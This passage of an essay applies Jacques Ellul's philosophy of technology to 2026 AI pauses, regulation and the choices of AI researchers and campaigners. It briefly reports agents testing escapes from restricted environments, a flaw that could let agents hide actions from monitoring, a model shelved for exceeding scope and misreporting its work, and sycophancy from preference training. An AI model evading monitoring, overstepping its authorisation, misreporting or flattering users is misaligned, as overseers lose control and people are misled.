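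OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, barred internet access, and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

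In late September OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that the new model outperformed GPT-6 Astra on one test at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, so the company extended its monitoring. OpenAI did hold back a model it considered unsafe, but it soon released a more capable one that could speed up the development of the next.

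Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. No incident prompted this latest delay, which will last at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

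*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving model capabilities to safety and security, and that more than a hundred others are due to follow. Smaller research continues and will recover some of the lost time. In early December, nobody could yet say what would follow the delay. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its safeguards are not ready by January.

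A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that the only evidence for the original and new dates comes from Anthropic's own documents. In October, the company described a delay of more than a month to investors as a business risk, before presenting it to the public as safety leadership. It also released new models in September and on 9 November, so the delay did not hold back anything it was about to sell. The author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also mentions another delay that seems to have involved a greater sacrifice. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

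### What the law adds

Mill owners escaped their trap when Parliament bound all of them at once, and Amodei now wants Congress to do the same for AI companies. The Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) lists his proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks of a leading model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Officials could halt the training or use of a model that failed to meet safety standards. Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and officials could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself.

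The laws that already bind developers are much weaker. Since January 2026 California has required the largest to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law lets officials stop a training run. The European Union's AI Act covers more, but in July the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported. A follower of Ellul could reasonably cite this as a case of lawmakers delaying a law when it conflicted with the technology.

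These laws still show that legislatures can impose duties on the whole industry, and a legislature that can demand a report may later demand a delay. The pauses show that companies can also restrain development. When Heystee wrote, the best-known call for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did. By the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their training, though probably more because of the incidents than the letters. The pauses lasted eleven days, two weeks and six weeks, which fits Heystee's estimate that people's control over technical development is "marginal at best" quite well. His claim that the social forces behind AI do not respond to calls for a pause fits 2026 less well than it fitted 2023.

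### How to tell steering from delay

Nearly all these decisions were about speed. Slowing down may prevent a disaster, but it leaves the goal unchanged, and Ellul wanted people to ask whether they should pursue that goal at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed risk of disaster and says that people can change the risk by how they build and govern AI. This is almost the reverse of Heystee's view. But Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

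Two recent proposals come closer to choosing a destination. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the leading laboratories to agree on a score that none of their models will pass until monitoring catches up. The score would measure perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that he has not named a first threshold and that no binding agreement exists. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people. If companies kept to such a limit permanently, they would be practising something like non-power, because they would be declining to build what they could.

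Some delays slow AI development more than others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes restrictions on what companies use to develop models, such as computing power, from delays in releasing finished ones. A late release doesn't slow the growth of models' capabilities, because the company can go on improving them in private. By this standard, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra didn't slow anything important, but Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining may have.

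The system absorbs a delay, in the sense that matters for Ellul's theory, if competition decides when the delay ends and the developers come out of it with the same plans as before. People are steering if they hold to some other standard when it costs them their place in the race. The following conditions would separate the two:

1. A company or government publishes the standard that developers must meet before they start or resume the work.
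2. People who do not work for the company check whether it has met the standard, and they publish the answer.
3. They find that it has not, at a time when a rival is about to overtake it.
4. The company leaves the work stopped until it meets the standard as first published.

Suppose that in 2030 a historian collects every case that meets the first three conditions. If companies mostly left the work stopped, people were steering and Heystee was wrong. If they mostly went ahead anyway, lowered the standard, or continued the work under another name, he was right. If every company passed its inspection on time, the cases would prove nothing, because nobody had to choose between keeping to the standard and staying in the race. If no company ever published a standard that outsiders could check, that would be weaker evidence for Heystee, because some companies might have kept strict standards privately.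 The standard and the inspections would be technique by Ellul's definition, but that wouldn't show that they had failed.

A law could face the same test. It would bind all American competitors, so the pressure to give way would come from abroad, and officials would have to keep an American model waiting while a Chinese one caught up. ChinaTalk thinks this pressure is weaker than many people suppose. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work closely. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would lose some of this help.

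Passing the test would not show that people were steering AI development enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause their research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. A company might faithfully hold out for three months against a published standard without making him any less worried.

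None of the pauses of 2026 meets all four conditions. OpenAI decided for itself that its defences were good enough to resume training on 1 October, and both companies had released new models in early September, soon after their summer pauses. The next opportunity to meet the conditions is Anthropic's decision in January 2027. If Anthropic publishes its standard, lets outside evaluators report on whether it has met it, and waits if they say it hasn't, even as OpenAI pulls ahead, Heystee will have to explain a counterexample. If it starts pretraining on schedule and only its own staff know why, outsiders will have learned very little about whether anyone is steering AI development.

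## What Ellul's hope would support in work on AI risk

People who work on AI have to choose what to do before anyone knows whether society can still steer it. Ellul never discussed AI laboratories or campaigns to pause AI, and he would probably have refused to write instructions for the people in them. We can only infer what he would recommend from his account of hope, his own conduct, and the advice he gave to people in other occupations.

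Ellul gave some of that advice to lawyers. He told Gill about a young father who struck his daughter. She fell on the pavement, and the injury left her crippled and blind. The prosecutor, defence lawyer and judge were all Christians whom Ellul knew well. The newspapers had portrayed the father as a scandal, but Ellul thought he was a good man with a temper who was devastated by what he had done. The father got 17 years in prison and hanged himself the next day. Ellul told the lawyers afterwards that they had not judged the man realistically. He thought lawyers were especially tempted by idealism, and that serving the law did not excuse failing to see what was in front of them.

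### The laboratory researcher

Suppose a manager at a leading AI company asks a researcher to build a system that can run experiments for a week without supervision. The researcher can build it but is not sure she should.

Realism would make her look first at how her company behaves. Huamani (2026) reported in September that Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to stay ahead of Chinese companies. She would want to know whether her company chose safety or speed the last time the two conflicted. She would also ask whether a colleague would finish the system if she declined, and how much her own curiosity and salary were influencing her.

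Ellul would distrust the procedure that often settles such questions. Companies test a model for dangerous abilities and continue the work if its scores fall below thresholds they chose in advance. This catches dangers that a busy researcher would miss, but it can also relieve her of the decision, because she only has to compare two numbers, as in Ellul's choice between three and four.

Non-power would allow the researcher to decline the work even if a colleague will do it instead, but Ellul probably wouldn't have told her to. He said that people should value a job to the extent that it is "creative and liberating", and admitted that this was hard to judge. Gill reminded him of Cornelius, a Roman centurion whom the apostle Peter converted and left in the army, although most Christian officers soon gave up their commissions. Ellul agreed that Christians should approach bankers and stockbrokers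 in the same way. He would presumably want the researcher to talk to others in her position, and would expect some of them to end up refusing.

The biologist Jacques Testart refused in this way. He helped to produce France's first test-tube baby, Amandine, in 1982. According to Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart*, he proposed in 1986 that doctors should never sort embryos, because sorting them could lead to eugenics. He also gave up his own research in that direction. Others went ahead, and in 1990 Alan Handyside's team in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had selected.

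Some of Ellul's French admirers have no respect for this kind of restraint. In 2019 Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble activist group, republished two texts by Charbonneau and Ellul as *Ellul & Charbonneau contre la fabrication de l’homme-machine*. In their preface they call Testart an arsonist turned fireman and repeat an old anti-nuclear slogan about unmasking the scientists and emptying the laboratories. Ellul was less severe. The criticism of Testart that they quote is Charbonneau's, while Ellul begins his text by looking for an alternative to both the advocates of reproductive freedom and the traditional moralists.

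Ellul would count Testart's refusal as an act because Testart gave up something he could have done. The refusal did not prevent embryo selection, and a researcher who refuses to build an AI system may have no more effect. She may also worry that a less careful colleague will take her place. Hope helps people act despite this uncertainty. Ellul told Gill that he did not ultimately know whether God accepted his choices, but that he trusted God's judgment and so could act freely. He also warned that people must not let self-criticism immobilize them. A researcher who doesn't share his faith can follow this warning, but she will need another reason for confidence.

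Refusing can be expensive. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI safety two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Accepting a loss is part of non-power, and it also made his warning easier to believe, because people often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to make their products sound powerful, and he had given up the shares that would have given him a reason to exaggerate.

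### Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026 and published his letter to colleagues as *Why I Left Anthropic*. He was proud of his work there, which included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company deployed. But he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the company and in society. He planned to write and hoped to take a poetry degree.

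PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called Sharma's resignation letter "one of the wackiest letters you'll ever read" and made fun of its footnotes and closing poem. The complaint about vagueness is partly fair. Sharma mentions pressure to set aside what matters most but gives no example of anyone giving in to it. He says in a footnote that he wrote about this in more detail in internal documents, which he had agreed to keep confidential.

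Aleteia, a Catholic website, connected Sharma's resignation with Ellul in a French essay that places humanity's future between fatalism and hope. It uses Ellul's theory to ask whether technology has permanently escaped human control. Sharma doesn't mention Ellul. He quotes poets and a Zen saying, and credits a Buddhist teacher with much of his inspiration. The essay also says Sharma complained that more powerful interests had often overridden his team's advice, but that complaint isn't in the letter he published. Without it, his resignation is much weaker evidence that nobody can steer AI.

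The essayist answers that people keep a small, fragile but real margin of freedom, even inside a system that seems autonomous, and she wonders whether poetry might be a form of resistance. This is close to what Ellul wrote about "little cracks of freedom". However, she also quotes the Catholic Church's summary of its social teaching that people can use technology for human good or to degrade people. Ellul did not think people could separate the good from the bad so easily.

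Sharma's letter is not fatalist. He writes that human wisdom must grow as fast as our power to affect the world, "lest we face the consequences", so he presumably thinks we could still avoid them. It is harder to say whether his resignation was an act of non-power or a loss to the work he had been doing, since it gave up his influence over defences he considered valuable. Ellul left city government after less than a year and then spent decades on other public work, so he could hardly have objected to the resignation itself, but he would probably have asked who was now looking after the defences.

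### The campaigner for a pause

Ellul had no objection to campaigning, since he fought the state's plans for the coast of Aquitaine without any assurance of winning. A campaigner for a pause in AI development who shared his realism would examine what she was asking for. To check that nobody is training a forbidden model, inspectors must know where the large collections of chips are and what people are running on them. If engineers learn to train equally dangerous models with fewer chips, the inspectors will have to watch smaller computers too. Ellul made the same argument about efficient policing. The campaigner might decide that the inspections were worth it, but she ought to tell her supporters about them.

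She would also have to think about her methods. Suppose an advertising agency tests forty slogans for her and finds that most people sign the petition when they read the false claim that scientists agree AI will kill everyone by 2035. If she refuses to use the slogan and accepts fewer signatures, she is practising non-power. Ellul would probably object to the testing as well, since he counted propaganda among the techniques that treat people as material. He would also tell her to be careful about gifts, because a campaign that depends on a donor with shares in one laboratory may find it easier to criticise the others.

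In 2026 such a campaigner found an ally in the pope. On 25 May, Leo XIV (2026) presented his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal teaching letter to the Church, and said that artificial intelligence must be "disarmed", or freed from the logics that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. He added that "decisions about technology must never be separated from conscience and responsibility", and quoted the apostle Paul's advice to keep awake. He assumes that people are still making decisions about AI and could make different ones, since it would be pointless to remind them of their responsibility for something inevitable.

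Ellul also wanted people to stay alert and take responsibility, but he would have questioned one of the pope's comparisons. Leo said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone and the common good, whereas Ellul thought nuclear power could not be separated from the bomb. If AI is similar, developers may be unable to disarm it without giving up some of its benefits. For example, a system that can find the weaknesses in a hospital's computers is useful to both the hospital and a thief. A campaigner who had read Ellul would admit this and would not promise people all of AI's benefits without the danger.

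Hope would help her most after a defeat. She could lose a vote in Congress, expect to lose the next one, and still return to work because she had not based her decision to do it on the chance of winning.

### The alignment researcher

Nearly all of an alignment researcher's methods are techniques by Ellul's definition, and the history of the best-known one fits his theory well. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems by showing people pairs of the systems' attempts and asking which was better. A second model learned to predict the answers, and the systems then practised until they scored well on its predictions. The method was partly meant for safety, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define. OpenAI later used it to help turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, which attracted a great many customers and made competition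 between laboratories much fiercer.

The method also caused a new problem. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so assistants trained on their preferences can learn to flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma studied its causes at Anthropic. One safety method had created the need for another, as faster weaving once created the need for faster spinning.

A realistic alignment researcher would therefore ask whether her work makes a model safer or mainly easier to sell. Often it does both. She would ask a similar question about safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Sharma wrote one of the first for AI. A company that writes a safety case has to state its reasons, and outsiders can find mistakes in them. But if a company writes fifty and never finds that a model is too dangerous to release,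 the safety case has probably become just a step in releasing models. Ellul would expect this. Something similar happened with environmental impact reports, which became a speciality for lawyers and officials.

Non-power is possible in technical work too. Developers can leave dangerous virology out of a model's training data and accept that honest virologists will find the model less useful. A researcher can refuse to sign a safety case she doesn't believe, even if this delays the release and means she loses a promotion.

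Ellul's own practice suggests that a safety method is not wrong just because it is a technique. The forged identity cards he supplied during the war were products of technique, since a forger studies inks and stamps and keeps whatever gets past the checkpoint. But Ellul had decided for reasons other than efficiency that the people who needed the cards should live. An alignment researcher can likewise use efficient methods if she chooses their purpose by some other standard. This defence is an inference from what Ellul did, and he might have objected that a secret network of neighbours was easier to keep to its purpose than a company with investors.

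Hope would also affect what a researcher expects from her work. In *Being Human in the Technological Society*, an essay published by the International Jacques Ellul Society, Forsberg argues that for Ellul, people's faith in technology enslaves them more than technology itself does. Forsberg quotes him as saying that everyone, technologists and ecologists alike, had been deluded, because they had built a world that excluded any initiative from God. Someone who expects a superintelligence to abolish disease and war has this kind of faith, as does someone who expects a clever enough training method to remove the danger for good. A researcher can give up both expectations and still correct faults in a model.

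### A motive that does not depend on the odds

Ellul's hope doesn't depend on the chance of success, which is the strongest reason to think it could support work on AI risk. Suppose a researcher thinks her field has a one in twenty chance of preventing a catastrophe. She can reasonably continue because so many lives are at stake. But this reason weakens whenever she lowers her estimate, and it disappears if she decides the chance is zero. Ellul thought hope begins when people have lost such expectations. In The New Atlantis, Samuel Matlack explains the difference by quoting the American farmer and writer Wendell Berry, for whom hope means "work for the present" and optimism means "making up a version of the future".

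A researcher whose hope keeps her working regardless of the odds may spend years on a useless project. Ellul habitually reconsidered his actions when events went against him. His example suggests that she can use evidence to decide which work to do, while hope remains her reason for working. If her method fails, she can drop it and try another without having to believe that the next one will probably succeed.

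Ellul's ethics also gives people a reason to value restraint. AI companies reward researchers for papers, models and products, so a researcher who decides not to build a dangerous system has produced nothing they reward. In Ellul's ethic of non-power, that decision counts as something she did. Ellul made non-power the subject of *Theology and Technique: Toward an Ethic of Non-Power* (Ellul, 2024), an unfinished book from the 1970s that his family and several scholars assembled after his death.

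### Choosing projects and trusting institutions

The argument that Ellul's view discourages work on AI risk starts with the villagers' problem before the flood, which was that hope gives no way to rank two decent courses of action. A donor with a million dollars would have the same problem choosing between a group that tests AI models and a campaign for a pause in AI development.

In his interview with Gill, Ellul said that he could not love his neighbour today without taking into account the economic problems of society, and that Christians who want to help the poor must first ask who the truly poor are. He evidently thought that people with good intentions also need facts, and the donor can take this as permission to find out what each group has achieved. But he offers no way to compare a law that might pass with a dangerous model that a tester might catch. She will have to borrow a method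 from economists or from charities that measure results. These methods are techniques in Ellul's sense, so she should be careful not to ignore what they can't measure, but she would make worse choices without them.

Ellul's distrust of institutions is a more serious problem. Matlack admires the false papers but admits that ending the tyranny probably still took the Allied invasion of Normandy. AI risk may also require large-scale organized action. If nine companies refuse to build a dangerous system and a tenth builds it, everyone bears the consequences. Preventing this would take inspectors, treaties and a great deal of planning, and Ellul expected such institutions to serve technique in the end.

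A defender can point to Ellul's thirty years in his church's national synod, which show that someone who shares his view can work in an institution without having much faith in it. But a treaty negotiator can't learn from his example what would make one agreement hold better than another, which she needs to know more than she needs encouragement.

Recent writers who use Ellul have mostly addressed people who have to live with technology, not people who could restrain it. Forsberg is concerned with how AI and social media change what it means to be human. Whitfield (2024), in *Jacques Ellul, Prophet of the Tech Age*, recommends a Christian outlook because it helps people "to weather the technological society". In 2020 the Ellul Forum asked for personal papers on how to use technology as an act of hope, which were to clarify a starting position rather than work out a detailed ethic. Such writing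 is useful to a parent or a pastor. But someone who thinks of AI as something to weather, like a storm that can't be stopped, will probably leave the treaty to others.

### If everyone will be saved

Ellul's belief in universal salvation raises an objection to work on AI risk, especially the risk of human extinction. If God will save everyone, extinction would send nobody to a worse eternal fate. A believer might conclude that extinction is not an ultimate loss, and that people who work to prevent it exaggerate its importance.

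This argument would also make a single murder unimportant, and Ellul plainly did not believe that. His conduct also counts against it. After he came to believe in universal salvation, he continued to work with young offenders and joined the campaign in Aquitaine. He said that the chapter of Romans in which he found that promise also led him into politics.

His idea of judgment gives a further reason. He told Gill that God keeps everything that has been good in a person and rejects what has been evil, rather than weighing up the life and rejecting the whole person. Ellul added that a person is formed gradually over a lifetime, and that what people are can't be separated from what they do. If so, a girl who dies at nine in a catastrophe loses something even though God saves her, because she never does most of what would have made her who she might have become. "Eschatology must be lived now,"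 Ellul said, and for him that included what people do for one another before the end.

These answers explain why the deaths would matter, but they don't fully explain why extinction would be worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone. Many people who work on AI risk think it would be far worse because it would also prevent the lives of all future generations. Ellul's promise of salvation concerns creatures who exist, and it is not clear that people who are never born lose anything. He could say that extinction would mean fewer human works survive in the new Jerusalem. But he was convinced that history would end in a rupture, so he did not expect the generations to continue indefinitely.

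His theology therefore lowers the stakes of extinction for someone who thinks it matters almost entirely because of the distant future, but they remain very high for anyone thinking about the people alive now. A researcher who shared Ellul's beliefs would still have good reason to prevent a catastrophe, but she might be less willing to neglect present harms in order to do so. If her company asked her to ignore an assistant that was making lonely people more isolated, on the grounds that only extinction really mattered, she would have reason to refuse.
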